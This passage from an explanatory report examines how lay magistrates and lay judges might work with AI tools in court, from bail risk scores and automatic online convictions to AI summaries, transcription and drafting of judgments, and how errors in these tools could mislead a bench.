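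Some of these gaps are in the data and could be closed. Clerks could record the seriousness of an assault, counties could share their records, and someone could attach the carer's email to her file, where a text tool might find it. But no tool can use a fact that nobody has told the court, and better records won't settle whether looking after a parent is a good enough reason to miss a hearing, which is a question about community standards.

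This is awkward for supporters of lay participation, because the people who learned the missing facts in Texas were professionals, who did so by listening to the defendant and the lawyers. A district judge could learn about the carer's situation in the same way. Lay magistrates add something only if they understand her answer better or think to ask a question that a lawyer would not. One of them may know, for example, how hard it is to find someone to sit with a confused man at two hours' notice. Lay magistrates may also rely on a few familiar cues, as professionals do. Manchanda and colleagues cite a 2001 study in which Dhami and Ayton were able to model British bail decisions with a short sequence of simple questions.

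### Whose experience the magistrates bring

Whether lay magistrates have this kind of knowledge depends partly on who they are. The Ministry of Justice's *Faster and fairer justice for victims thanks to major magistrate recruitment drive* reports that 14% of magistrates are from ethnic minorities, rising to 31% in London. The Open University's *Magistrates* gives a 2020 figure for their age. Sackman's (2026) written answer to Parliament, *Magistrates*, describes the people who joined in 2024/25.

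| | Magistrates in post | Appointed in 2024/25 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnic minority | 14% | 23% |
| Age | 82% over 50 (in 2020) | 41% under 50 |
| Occupation | Over 90% from white-collar careers, according to Rutherford | About 3% from routine or manual jobs |

On these figures the new magistrates are younger than those in post, but hardly any do manual work. Whether they are more ethnically diverse is less certain. The Ministry of Justice's *Diversity of the judiciary* (2025) put the ethnic minority share of the same intake at 13%, about the same as among magistrates in post. The Ministry corrected its ethnicity and occupation figures in July 2025, which probably explains why Sackman's later answer gives 23%. The occupation figures are the weakest. Rutherford gives no source for hers, and as late as December 2025 Sackman told Parliament in another written answer, *Magistrates* (2025), that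 too few magistrates had declared their background for any meaningful analysis. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Judicial diversity statistics 2026* (2026) announced the first data on judges' and magistrates' socio-economic background.

Recruitment explains part of the imbalance. The Ministry of Justice's *Diversity of the Judiciary 2026* (2026) followed applications made between April 2023 and March 2025 through three stages: the eligibility checks, a test of judgement in realistic situations, and the interview. People in manual and service jobs were less likely than professionals to get through each stage. Ethnic minority applicants and those under 40 were also less likely to get through the first two. The ministry counts rejected and withdrawn applications together, so the figures can't show whether selectors turned these people down or they gave up on a process that could take more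 than a year.

District judges may have as much in common with defendants as magistrates do. Transform Justice, a campaign group, reported in an undated post that a higher share of district judges than of magistrates came from ethnic minorities. That may have changed, but it is a reason not to assume that lay magistrates are more representative.

The Justice Committee's *MPs warn of 'unrealistic' demands on magistrates' courts* cites the Lammy Review of 2017, which concluded that jury verdicts were among the few parts of the justice system where ethnic minority defendants did not face disproportionate outcomes. That finding doesn't carry over to magistrates, who sit as three volunteers who applied for the role rather than twelve people chosen at random. The committee wants a national target for a representative magistracy by 2035.

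A bench's make-up is only a rough guide to what its members know. Magistrates over 50 may well have looked after a parent, and could understand a carer better than a younger and more diverse bench. They may be less able to understand the situation of a 19-year-old whose employer changes his shifts by text the night before.

Sentencing ought to be a more direct test, because if magistrates know more about defendants' lives, they should sentence differently from district judges. The evidence is thin and old. The 1990 work that found lay magistrates more lenient predates the detailed sentencing guidelines that now limit both groups' choices. District judges also tend to take longer and more complex cases, so a simple comparison of prison rates would be misleading. A convincing test would randomly assign similar cases to the two kinds of bench, then check whether the reasons given for lighter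 or heavier sentences include facts about the defendant's life.

### Do lay judges in Taiwan punish more harshly?

Lay members may also bring the community's anger into court. Lee (2026), in *Criminal Adjudication and Global Citizenship*, examined all 128 judgments that Taiwanese courts with lay judges issued between January 2023 and January 2026. She argues that heavy media coverage of homicide, child abuse and fatal drunk driving leads lay judges to favour severe punishment, which she calls "penal populism".

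Her main evidence is that 18 of 51 homicide cases (35%) ended in a life sentence, which she believes is above the historical norm for professional judges. She also points out that higher courts reversed ten verdicts on appeal, and in at least four of those cases reduced a life sentence or a long fixed term.

This is weak support for the claim. Lee gives no figure for the historical norm and has no comparison group of cases that professionals decided alone. Three professional judges sat on every panel, so we can't attribute a harsh sentence to the six lay judges without knowing how each person voted. Lee did not measure what the lay judges had read or watched. Fatal drunk driving is one of her main examples of media pressure, but none of those 40 cases ended in a life sentence and only three led to a reversal. She reports no average sentence for them.

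The appeal figures also have problems. The outcomes she lists add up to 122 cases, not 128, and the reversals in her table of offences add up to 11, not ten. Her reversal rate of 7.8% is ten reversals divided by all 128 cases. The rate would be about 11% if she counted only the 90 appeals that the higher courts had dealt with. Those courts dismissed 78 of the 90, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that lay judges regularly push sentences too high.

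A better study would compare sentences for the same offences before and after January 2023, allowing for differences in the facts. Until someone does that, Lee's claim remains a plausible hypothesis. Her practical suggestion is modest enough to try anyway. Lay judges are taught procedure and basic law before a trial, and she would add exercises on recognising their own biases.

Even if she is right, lay judges may still have brought community standards to court, because those standards can be harsh. People who value lay judges for their sense of what the community thinks can't count it only when it favours the defendant. They can reply that the law limits how far public feeling may raise a sentence, but that makes the professional judge's knowledge of those limits more important and the lay contribution smaller.

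The third premise is the least secure. There is good evidence that facts missing from the data change bail decisions, but much less that lay members discover or understand those facts better than an attentive professional judge does.

### Three meanings of fairness

People who disagree about AI in court often have different things in mind when they call a decision fair.

The first meaning is that like cases get like treatment. Two defendants with the same record and charge should get the same answer, whoever is sitting. A formula does this well if everyone agrees on which facts make cases alike. A formula that leaves out caring duties, for example, treats a carer who missed court twice because of them the same as a man who simply did not bother to come, while one that includes them can treat the two cases differently.

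Fairness can also mean equal error rates across groups. For example, among people who would have come back to court, the share wrongly kept in custody should be the same for women and men, and across ethnic groups. Courts can check this only with records of many decisions and what happened afterwards, not from a single case. Where groups miss court at different rates, it can be impossible to equalise every kind of error at once.

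A decision can also be called fair because the person got a hearing and the court listened. The carer should be able to explain her two absences to people who have not made up their minds and can still change the result. A bench that heard her out would meet this standard even if it wrongly kept her in custody, but a correct decision based on a form nobody read would not.

Listening and consistency can conflict. Listening can bring out new facts that give a bench reasons to treat two defendants with similar records differently. If only articulate defendants manage to explain themselves, careful listening could even widen the gap in error rates between groups. Assigning consistency to the tool and listening to the lay members doesn't resolve the conflict, because the court has to produce one decision. It needs to settle whose view prevails when they differ, and there are four different arrangements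 for doing this.

### The tool as clerk

In the most cautious arrangement, the tool gathers and organises material but does not suggest an outcome. In the carer's case, it would list the charge, the two missed dates, the warrant and any messages she had sent. The magistrates would then question her lawyer and decide.

The strongest argument for this arrangement is that it leaves the hearing intact. It could also improve the hearing, because a tool with access to the court's inbox might find an email that a busy member of staff had missed. The magistrates would then know before anyone spoke that the sender had tried to warn the court. Errors are also easier to catch in a list than in a score.

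One drawback of using the tool as a clerk is that its list is never quite neutral. If the tool can't access the inbox, it might write "no reason recorded" beside each date, and a tired bench could easily read that as "no reason". This arrangement also does little for consistency, because two benches with the same accurate list could still reach opposite results, as the Texas magistrates apparently did with similar records. A court that worries mainly about unequal treatment will want the tool to do more.

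For the carer it probably works well, as long as somebody asks her why she wasn't there.

### The tool as second opinion

Here the tool also estimates the risk that the defendant will miss court, or recommends an outcome, and the bench is free to disagree. The idea is familiar from medicine, where a second doctor may catch what the first missed.

The main argument for using an AI tool is that unaided judgement is weak. Manchanda and colleagues cite an analysis of New York bail decisions by Kleinberg and others, who estimated that a statistical model could cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime, or cut crime by up to 24.7% with no increase in jailing. These are estimates of what would have happened if judges had followed the model, not results from a court that used it, but they are large. A second opinion might also help a new magistrate who does not know how other benches treat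 a defendant who has missed two court dates.

A second opinion is useful only if it adds information. In the carer's case, the tool would rate her as high risk because she missed two dates, which the magistrates already know. If they weigh the missed dates themselves and then rely on the score, they count the same fact twice, and the score feels like independent confirmation. The score doesn't take into account the day centre or the sitter. A bench that believes her account should therefore treat the score as an estimate for defendants with her record in general, most of whom may have had a worse excuse.

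A lay magistrate may lack the confidence to set aside an AI tool's score when a decimal point makes it look precise. Courts could help by printing, beside every score, the facts used to calculate it and a note that these exclude the reasons for any missed court date. The magistrate could then see that a carer's explanation for missing court was new information.

### The tool deciding minor cases

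A court could let an automatic system decide simple cases and send only the disputed ones to a person. England and Wales have come close to this, without AI, through automatic online conviction.

Section 3 of the *Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022* created the procedure, under which an adult accused of an eligible offence could plead guilty online, accept a conviction and pay a preset penalty without any magistrate looking at the case. Eligible offences are minor ones that only magistrates' courts try and that don't carry a prison sentence. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Magistrates' Courts Act 1980*, defendants would have to opt in and offer no mitigating circumstances, and would have a short cooling-off period to change their minds. Defendants could still choose to have a magistrate deal with their case.

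The Ministry of Justice planned to start automatic online convictions with three offences. Its *Automatic Online Convictions and Penalties (AOCP)* sets out fines of £66 for travelling by train without a valid ticket, £80 for doing so by tram and £123 for fishing without a rod licence. A 40% surcharge would bring the train fine to £92.40, and the defendant would also pay compensation of up to £10 and the prosecution's costs.

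Nobody appears to have been convicted this way. *The Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 (Commencement No. 4) Regulations 2023* brought section 3 into force in November 2023, but the procedure cannot be used until further regulations name the offences it covers. Ministers laid a draft before Parliament on 4 December 2023 and withdrew it on 23 January 2024, according to UK Parliament's *Magistrates' Courts Act 1980 (Automatic Online Conviction and Standard Statutory Penalty)* (2023). No replacement seems to have followed.

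Critics sometimes underrate the case for the procedure. It is voluntary, the defendant knows the exact penalty in advance, and everyone who commits the same offence pays the same fine. Most of these defendants would otherwise go through the single justice procedure, so they would not be giving up much of a hearing. Magistrates would gain time for cases where their judgement matters more.

But the same fine is harder on a poorer defendant. Magistrates take account of what a defendant can afford, which the automatic procedure would not do. In its equality assessment, the ministry accepts that people on low incomes might pay more than they do now, and people on high incomes less. It responds that the website would explain this, so poorer defendants "should be motivated to opt out". To decide whether to do so, someone with little money, and perhaps little confidence with forms, would have to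 guess what a magistrate would have fined them.

Fair Trials' *Online guilty pleas* argues that the procedure doesn't do enough to ensure that people get legal advice, or to protect vulnerable defendants and those with limited English. Some of them may plead guilty when they have a defence. In the government's 2016 consultation, a fifth of respondents opposed the idea. Some objected that no judge would be involved, and others thought defendants should have their day in court.

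The ministry insisted that nobody would be "sentenced by a computer or algorithm", according to Legal Futures' *Computer says 'guilty'*. This is right in the sense that no system would assess the individual, because ministers would have set the penalty beforehand. But a fixed rule that turns a guilty plea into a £66 fine is an algorithm in the ordinary sense of the word. Its best feature is that it is simple enough for anyone to check whether it has worked correctly.

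None of this could decide the carer's bail. Her whole case consists of mitigating circumstances, which the online procedure excludes, and she has not chosen to let a system decide whether she goes to prison. Suppose a court nevertheless put defendants in custody automatically after two missed dates and let them appeal to magistrates the next morning. She might well win, but her father would already have spent the night alone.

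An appeal protects people only if the harm can wait until the appeal is heard, as a small fine usually can. A sensible automatic bail rule could therefore release people but never detain them. Harris County's prompt release for ordinary misdemeanours works like this. The carer's missed court dates would probably exclude her from automatic release, but she would then get a hearing rather than be detained automatically.

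### Lay members reviewing the tool across many cases

In the fourth arrangement, lay members review a tool's performance across hundreds of cases, either in addition to or instead of responding to its output for each defendant. Magistrates in England and Wales already do something similar on local panels that review samples of police cautions. A panel for a bail tool might meet every few months with an analyst. It would look at error rates for different groups, read some files in full and ask defendants' lawyers what the records had left out.

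This would put lay judgement where it has the most influence. How much a missed court date should count is a question about community standards, and a tool's designers answer it for every defendant when they choose what to record. Suppose the panel read 50 cases in which the tool had given a high score because of missed dates, and found that 15 of the defendants had contacted the court beforehand. The panel could ask the court to record absences with prior notice separately and test the tool again. No single bench would have seen the pattern, because each would have heard only one such case.

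It is also the only arrangement of the four in which lay members would have the figures to examine whether error rates are equal across groups. They would need help interpreting the figures, and the professional judge's role would also change, from advising on one case to explaining what the law permits the tool to take into account.

The panel is open to serious objections. If it meets in March, it can do nothing for a woman the court locked up in January. Its members would come from the same pool of mostly older, white-collar volunteers, and might overlook the same problems the designers did. They could also approve whatever the analyst showed them, particularly if the analyst worked for the department that bought the tool. To be worth its members' time, the panel would have to choose its own sample of cases and publish its findings, and the court would have to answer them or stop using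 the tool.

Review also can't replace the hearing, because it depends on what hearings reveal. If no bench asks the carer why she missed court, her reasons never enter the file, and the panel will later count her simply as a defendant who failed to appear. For bail decisions, a court could reasonably combine hearings and review, with a tool that only organises the papers and a lay panel that checks what the tool leaves out. The court would be wise to add a risk score only after the panel had seen how the score rated people like her.

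## Using AI to summarise files, transcribe hearings and draft reasons

An AI tool that summarises a case file has to leave most of it out, and the court may use the same software to transcribe the hearing and draft its reasons. An error in the summary can then reappear in the judgment in more polished wording, even though organising the papers seems like the safest use of AI in a court.

In England and Wales, lay magistrates also sit in the family court. Suppose a couple have separated, and the father wants their seven-year-old daughter to stay with him every other weekend. The mother objects because he used to drink heavily, and he replies that he stopped a year ago. Three magistrates, helped by a legal adviser, must decide and give written reasons. Suppose also that the court has a tool that summarises the papers, transcribes the hearing and drafts the reasons. The English pilots don't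 give magistrates anything like this, but courts in one country or another have tried each part of it.

### From 540 pages to four

Family magistrates have good reason to want summaries. The Magistrates' Association's *Response to Independent Review of the Criminal Courts* (2025) reports that the bundle, the papers magistrates read before a hearing, commonly exceeds 500 to 600 pages in private family disputes. Much of it consists of WhatsApp screenshots, old allegations and irrelevant material. The figure comes from magistrates on the association's committees and senior magistrates around the country, not from a count of bundles. It doesn't apply to criminal cases.

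The association's members are interested in tools that could summarise a bundle, find duplicated text and pick out the main issues, but only once the courts' basic systems work. They describe outdated laptops, many of them without Word, and portals that crash while magistrates are reading. Poor systems also affect whether a summary can be right. In private family cases, magistrates can't see the whole court file and rely on emailed bundles, which may be out of date or have documents missing. The parties' position statements often arrive the night before the hearing or the same morning, and a summary produced before they arrive would leave them out, however good the tool was.

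Hogeschool Leiden's *GAI als onderzoekstool binnen de Rechtspraak* (2026), a slide deck on generative AI as a research tool for Dutch courts, puts the usual criminal file at 1,000 pages or more. A judge might ask a language model to build a timeline from the file or collect all the chat messages in one overview. The slides also suggest asking for hypotheses about each person's role, which goes well beyond summarising. Dutch criminal courts have no lay judges, but German panels can include them, and a presiding judge who asked for such hypotheses there would have a theory of who did what before the lay judges had heard a witness.

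The Dutch judiciary (de Rechtspraak) tried AI summaries at its Central Appeals Tribunal in 2024, according to its *Jaaroverzicht 2024 AI activiteiten Rechtspraak*. In its AI strategy, *Responsible and innovative*, it expects AI to play a major role in summarising large files and drafting judgments. But judges may not yet use the judiciary's own chatbot, RechtspraakGPT, for either task. Beekhof and de Kluiver (2026), both lawyers on the staff of a Dutch court, explain in *AI en rechtspraak* that the chatbot does not meet the EU's requirements for high-risk systems and will probably need at least five more years to do so. Since December 2025, staff who have taken a compulsory course may use the chatbot for other work, such as scheduling and letters.

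### Three errors in one summary

The parents' bundle has 540 pages, and the tool reduces it to four. The summary reads well, but it contains three different errors.

| Error | What the summary contains | What the bundle contains |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | "The father completed an alcohol course" | A doctor's letter referring him to a course, and nothing to show that he went |
| Omission | No mention of overnight stays | A message on page 412 in which the mother thanks him for a weekend in August when their daughter slept at his flat |
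| Shift of emphasis | Five sentences on a drunken argument in 2021 and one on the past year | One page on the argument and 60 pages of messages about ordinary visits |

An invention is a statement that the case papers don't support. Ordinary-sounding inventions are easy to miss. Beekhof and de Kluiver give the example of a dispute over a faulty car. The papers show that the car developed defects soon after delivery and went to a garage several times. A language model might add that the buyer complained to the seller in time, because buyers in such cases usually do, although neither party has claimed it. That detail could decide the case. The example is a warning based on how these models work, not a count of real errors, but it explains why an invented fact often seems plausible.

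Inventions are the easiest of the three to catch once somebody checks. If the tool gives a page number for each statement, the legal adviser can turn to the doctor's letter and see that it is only a referral. Without page numbers, she has to search the whole bundle to confirm that there is no certificate.

A shift of emphasis is harder to find because every sentence may be true. The 2021 argument happened, so the adviser would tick all five sentences about it. She would notice the problem only if she knew how much of the bundle concerned the past year, or what the parents thought important. Beekhof and de Kluiver describe a version of this in which the model's output makes a fact central although the parties gave it less weight. A lawyer for the father would probably object, but many parents in these cases don't have a lawyer.

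Omission is the hardest error to notice for a lay member who has read only the summary, because nothing in the text shows her that something is missing. A witness may contradict an invented statement, and a reader may sense that five sentences about one evening is a lot. But the summary doesn't mention the August weekend at all, so a magistrate who doesn't know about it has no reason to ask the mother why she agreed to it, and the mother has no reason to bring it up.

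Experience helps a little. A judge who has decided hundreds of these disputes knows what such bundles usually contain and may ask whether the child has ever stayed overnight. A magistrate with ten years in the family court may do the same. Someone on a first case, as every lay judge in Japan is likely to be, lacks that knowledge. This inference is reasonable but would need testing with lay members.

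Reading the bundle itself, as the English guidance requires, is the surest protection against omissions. German lay judges ordinarily can't do this because they don't get the file.

### Which statements to check first

A legal adviser won't have time to check the whole summary against the bundle, and a quick check achieves little. Suppose the four-page summary contains 120 statements of fact, and each has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that all 120 are right is 0.98^120, or about 9%, so there is about a 91% chance that the summary contains at least one error. On average, it will contain two or three.

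The adviser has time to check 30 randomly chosen statements of the 120 against the bundle. The chance that all 30 are right is 0.98^30, or about 55%, so she has only a 45% chance of finding an error. If she finds none, there is still an 84% chance that the other 90 contain at least one. She would need to check about 80 statements to have an 80% chance of finding an error.

Real errors are less evenly spread. A tool that confuses the father with the grandfather may do so throughout a summary, so some summaries will have a dozen errors and others none. The 2% is also only an assumption. If the adviser doesn't know the tool's error rate, 30 correct statements are only weak evidence that it is accurate, because a tool that gets nearly one statement in ten wrong would still get all 30 right about 5% of the time.

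She would do better to start with the statements the decision depends on. There may be ten in this case, including when the father last drank, whether he took the course and whether any professional has advised against overnight stays. If she checks all ten carefully, she should catch any error among them, whereas a random sample of 30 would include any given one only a quarter of the time. On the same assumptions, there is an 18% chance that at least one of the ten is wrong, which is far too high for a decision about a child. She could then check names, dates, amounts and the word "not", where a small slip can reverse the meaning.

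But checking the summary's 120 statements will never reveal an omission, because the missing fact isn't among them. The adviser has to work from the bundle to the summary instead, and opening pages at random doesn't help much. If only one of the 540 pages mentions the August weekend, reading 50 at random gives her about a 9% chance of finding it.

It would be quicker to ask each parent, before the hearing, to list the four or five facts they most want the magistrates to know. The adviser could then compare the lists with the summary. The father would certainly mention August, even if the mother did not. But the adviser would need half an hour for this, and the Magistrates' Association says family advisers are constantly dealing with emergencies because their courts lack ushers and case progression staff. Using summaries to save the magistrates' time may therefore only move the work to the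 adviser.

### Transcribing the hearing

At the hearing, a nurse from an alcohol clinic gives evidence for the father. She tells the magistrates that "his CDT was normal in March". CDT is a blood marker that rises with heavy drinking, so this is good evidence that he has stopped. The tool transcribes "CDT" as "CBT", a talking therapy. When it turns the transcript into notes, it changes the odd-sounding sentence to "the father completed CBT in March". The sentence now makes sense, and it fits the alcohol course that the tool invented earlier. A magistrate who reads both documents may think that each confirms the other.

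This example is also hypothetical, but Justice Transcribe, the tool that immigration judges tested, works in the same two stages. According to the Justice AI Unit's *Justice Transcribe in Courts*, it produces text as people talk and then turns that text into notes. It can transcribe a word wrongly in the first stage, and the notes it produces in the second can contain any of the errors that a summary can.

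The tool has spread quickly. The Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan Explorer*, a web page that tracks the department's projects, reports that the tool has moved from a pilot to national use in the Immigration and Asylum Chamber. The same page lists the tool's entry in the government's public register of algorithms as still in progress. People who appear before the chamber may therefore encounter the tool before they can read an official account of how it works. Judges there are under pressure to decide quickly, with a record 104,400 asylum appeals waiting, according to Eastern Eye.

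Official statements about accuracy are encouraging but vague. Sackman (2026) told Parliament in a written answer, *Criminal Proceedings*, that tests in the chamber had "evidenced strong accuracy", but gave no figure. She promised procedures for finding, challenging and correcting errors as part of any wider use. Another ministerial answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Criminal Proceedings*, added that the courts service would need to define the evidential status of AI transcripts, that is, whether a court may treat them as the record of what a witness said.

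The government doesn't appear to have published an error rate for Justice Transcribe in any court. A better test is planned in the Crown Court, where contractors now produce the transcripts and must meet set accuracy standards. The Ministry of Justice has announced a study of whether its own tool could meet those standards more quickly and cheaply. Law Gazette reports that, if the study succeeds, victims could receive machine-made transcripts free of charge.

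Even a published figure would need careful reading, because the usual measure counts every error equally. This measure, the word error rate, is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. A two-hour hearing might contain 18,000 words, so an error rate of 3% would mean about 540 errors. Most would be harmless, such as "a" for "the", but writing "CBT" for "CDT" would also count as only one error. A court should therefore ask for separate error rates for names, numbers, negatives and technical terms. It should also ask how the tool copes with strong accents and with people speaking through an interpreter, because an average can hide poor results for the people who most need an accurate record.

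Brian Thornton, a journalism lecturer, expects AI transcription to make mistakes with names, places and experts' vocabulary, and worries even more that it will invent plausible text. The Justice Gap's *Government plans to use AI to make court transcripts* reports his concerns, but also shows how expensive transcripts can be under the present system. One woman was quoted £30,000 for a full transcript of her trial. The MP David Davis was quoted £100,000 for a transcript of another trial, and the price fell to £9,000 when he pressed the court. A cheap transcript with some errors may be more useful to a victim or an appellant than a perfect one they can't afford.

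Magistrates' courts often make no audio recording, so the alternative to an AI transcript is the notes someone took while trying to listen. Those notes contain errors too, and researchers could check both against a recording. The AI tool may prove more accurate. But a wrong transcript is more dangerous than a wrong note if everyone assumes the transcript is complete. The court should keep the recording at least until the time for an appeal has passed, so that the magistrates can play back a witness's answer.

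Lay magistrates in the criminal courts are more likely to encounter these errors in probation reports. The Ministry of Justice is running a court pilot of a tool that drafts notes from recorded interviews for pre-sentence reports. The probation officer reviews the draft, which is only one of several sources for the report. This is sensible because the officer was at the interview. But she is also the only person who can easily spot an omission, so it matters a lot whether she reads the draft the same afternoon or a week and 20 interviews later.

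Probation officers used Justice Transcribe in their ordinary work to summarise more than 1.5 million meetings between October 2025 and mid-September 2026. Bicer reports the ministry's estimate that the tool could save the equivalent of 18,750 days a year. The National Audit Office's *Productivity improvement* presents the project as a practical example for other departments. Magistrates who rely on probation reports would also want to know how often officers have to correct the notes and what kinds of mistakes they find.

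### Deciding before or after the draft

After the hearing, the three magistrates retire to discuss the case. The court could use its drafting tool at two different points.

In the first version, the magistrates decide before anyone opens the tool. They agree that the daughter may stay with her father every other weekend as long as he doesn't drink while she is there. They tell the legal adviser their reasons: the nurse's evidence, the August weekend that came up in the father's answers, and a year of visits without trouble. The adviser enters the decision and reasons into the tool, which puts them into clear paragraphs, and the magistrates read the result before they sign it.

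In the second version, the tool writes a draft from the summary and the transcript before the magistrates start deliberating. The draft refuses overnight stays and relies mainly on the argument in 2021, because the summary emphasised it. Nobody has to accept the draft, but three people who hadn't yet made up their minds now have a complete, well-written judgment in front of them, and anyone who disagrees has to argue against it. Their discussion therefore starts from the summary's shift of emphasis.

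Drafting early could help because judges sometimes find, when they try to write down their reasons, that they cannot justify a decision. A draft could expose this problem while they can still change the decision. To get this benefit, a court could ask the tool for two drafts, one for each outcome, and compare their weakest points. Even then, the magistrates should each say what they think before the court asks for the drafts.

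Even when the bench decides before using a drafting tool, giving the tool only the outcome means the bench no longer tests its decision by writing the reasons. The tool can produce fluent reasons for almost any decision, including a bad one. *The Judicial Duty to State Reasons in the Age of Automation* (Hendrickx, 2024) treats the duty to give reasons as an essential part of a fair trial. That duty means little if the written reasons are not the ones that persuaded the court. The magistrates should therefore settle their reasons as well as the result before the tool writes anything, even if they only record them in a five-line handwritten note.

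Advocatie, a Dutch legal news site, reports that judges in a Rotterdam criminal court used AI in 2025 to structure and word the part of a judgment that explains the sentence. The judges and a court lawyer went through the tool's suggestions and changed them where necessary. They insisted that AI had neither taken nor prepared any decision. They liked the speed and the clear structure, but thought that public tools were of limited use and considered a closed system that could handle confidential data.

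The trial shows that professional judges can work in this order. It is weak evidence that the order prevents errors, because it involved a single judgment and the judges were assessing their own experiment. They rightly kept sensitive personal information out of the tool. But the reasons for a sentence often depend on the defendant's health, family or debts, so the judges would have had to write that part themselves, as perhaps they should anyway.

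Winkler Partners' *Taiwan Courts to Introduce AI-Assisted Judgment Drafting*, a law firm article from November 2023, describes a planned system trained on 25 years of judgments. The judge first enters whether the defendant is guilty, whether he confessed and which articles of law apply. The tool then drafts the full judgment, including the sentence. So the judge decides guilt before seeing a draft, but may see a proposed sentence before settling on one.

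Some legislators in Taiwan feared that the drafting tool would be a "guilty judgement generator". The judiciary answered that judges would still find the facts and make the final decision. It also narrowed the first pilot to drink-driving cases in two district courts. Taiwan's lay judges hear only serious crimes, so they would not have used the tool. If the courts ever extended it to those cases, drafting the sentence early would be a mistake, because lay judges have tended to have the most influence on sentencing.

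In 2025 two federal judges in the United States, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, issued decisions with errors so obvious that the parties noticed at once. heise online's *AI Garbage Exposed in US Judgments* reports the explanations they gave to Senator Charles Grassley. Neals wrote that a law student intern had used ChatGPT without permission. Wingate wrote that an assistant had used Perplexity, another AI tool, for a preliminary draft. Both judges said their offices had skipped the several stages of review that such drafts normally go through, but neither explained why. Both withdrew and replaced their decisions.

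A lay bench faces the same problem, because it also relies on someone else to prepare text. If a legal adviser uses a chatbot for a first draft, the magistrates will receive it with the adviser's authority, and they are less likely than a federal judge to recognise a false point of law. Neals says he had forbidden AI in his chambers, but only verbally. A written rule would be clearer, though the magistrates should also ask whether AI was used in a draft, as they would ask about the papers for the hearing.

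The American errors were discovered because the parties had written decisions to compare with the documents. Someone who hears the reasons read aloud once in a busy courtroom is much less likely to notice an error. The parents in the family case should get the written reasons while they still have time to appeal.

### Asking a chatbot about the case

A judge can also bring AI into the reasons by asking a chatbot for a fact. In 2024 a Dutch judge in Nijmegen ruled on a homeowner's complaint that a storey added to another house had made his solar panels work less well. DutchNews.nl's *Dutch judge uses ChatGPT to help reach a verdict* (2024) reports that the judge, relying partly on ChatGPT, estimated that panels from 2009 last 25 to 30 years, and settled on 27.5. He also asked it about the price of electricity. A court spokesman said that ChatGPT was only one of several sources and had not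 been decisive.

The judge's estimate of the panels' lifespan could have mattered a good deal. Some experts think panels can last 40 years, which would have left panels from 2009 with about 25 years in 2024, roughly twice as many as the judge estimated. Beekhof and de Kluiver object that Dutch civil judges may not add facts, except for matters of common knowledge, and must let the parties respond to anything they rely on. The judge would have done better to ask the two neighbours for evidence. To his credit, he disclosed his use of the chatbot in his judgment, where everybody could criticise it.

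Most private use leaves no such trace. In spring 2025, a Dutch appeal judge told a conference that judges and court staff were opening ChatGPT 3,000 to 4,000 times a month on official devices, although the judiciary strongly discouraged it. Nobody seems to have counted how often lay magistrates or lay judges open it on their own phones.

Suppose a German lay judge goes home after the first day of an assault trial and asks a chatbot when self-defence is allowed. She may get a confident answer based on American law. The presiding judge can correct the mistake if the lay judge repeats it during deliberation, but not if she votes on it without mentioning it. The danger is greater for a jury, which deliberates without a judge, and for a magistrate who decides cases alone and doesn't think to ask the legal adviser.

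The National Law Review's *A New Threat to a Fair Trial* (2026) argues that chatbots are a bigger problem for juries than search engines. Jurors probably know that a Wikipedia page is informal, but a chatbot's answer looks like proper legal advice, with citations. The article reports no civil verdict overturned because a juror used AI. That is only slightly reassuring, since a court would have to find out which chatbot the juror used, what it answered and whether the answer affected the verdict. The article offers advice to defence lawyers and has no data on what jurors do.

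Beekhof and de Kluiver cite a 2025 study by Schneiders and others that gives some support to the worry. It found that people without legal training were more willing to act on legal advice from AI than on a lawyer's when they didn't know which was which. The participants were not lay judges, and a lay judge who opens ChatGPT knows the advice comes from AI. The finding applies better to a note that an adviser has prepared using AI but not labelled as such.

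The *National Law Review* article recommends that judges forbid generative AI by name, because jurors may not think of a chatbot as "internet research". Courts with lay judges could adopt the same instruction, but they should also give lay judges another way to raise questions. A lay judge may have a sensible question about self-defence in the evening, and will have less reason to ask a chatbot if the presiding judge asks every morning whether anyone thought of something overnight.

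As national chairman of the Magistrates' Association, Mark Beattie told members that defendants in the single justice procedure were also using ChatGPT, to help write their mitigation when they entered a plea online. Magistrates had noticed striking similarities between different defendants' explanations. He was concerned that some of the text might be untrue or might come from another country's law, and that a magistrate working from papers alone cannot question the defendant.

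Similar wording doesn't prove that a story is false. People who travel without a ticket tend to give similar excuses, and solicitors' letters often sound alike. Beekhof and de Kluiver have seen some people without lawyers in Dutch civil cases file muddled AI texts full of irrelevant law, while others use AI to explain their position more clearly than they could have alone. A magistrate who held polished English against people would mostly be penalising those who needed help to write it.

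The magistrate can look for specific details. "My mother went into hospital on 3 March and I ran for the train" gives her a date, and the defendant could send the admission letter, whereas anyone could write "I was under considerable personal strain and deeply regret my actions". If a specific claim like the first would change the penalty but nothing supports it, the magistrate can send the case to a hearing and ask the defendant about it.

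## How to read a risk score at bail and sentence

A risk score is produced by a formula that weights each recorded fact about a defendant and combines them into a single estimate. Somebody then chooses a cut-off, and any defendant above it counts as high risk. Lay members who see only the word "high" can't tell how much it reflects the prediction and how much it reflects the choice of cut-off.

### From nine facts to a recommendation

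The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which some American courts use for bail decisions, is simple enough to calculate by hand. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) lists its nine factors: the defendant's age, whether the current offence is violent, any pending charge, earlier convictions for misdemeanours, for felonies and for violence, court dates missed in the past two years, older missed dates, and any earlier sentence of imprisonment. It does not use race or gender. The tool uses different combinations of these factors to predict whether the defendant will miss court, be arrested again, or be arrested for a new violent offence.

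The weights reflect how strongly each fact was associated with each outcome in past cases. According to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk tools, they appear to come from logistic regression, which estimates how much each fact multiplies the odds of an outcome. In an invented example, 10% of defendants with none of the risk factors miss court, which is odds of 1 to 9. If a pending charge multiplies the odds by 1.5 and a recent missed date by 3, a defendant with both has odds of 4.5 to 9, or a one in three chance of missing court. The PSA's designers seem to have rounded the weights to whole numbers so that court staff could add up points.

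Stanford Law School (2019) gives the range of points as 0 to 7 for missing court, 0 to 13 for a new arrest and 0 to 7 for a new violent arrest. Staff convert the first two totals to scales of one to six, and the third to a yes-or-no flag. A score of 4 out of 6 therefore doesn't mean a 67% chance of missing court. To estimate that chance, a court needs local records of what share of released defendants with a 4 missed court.

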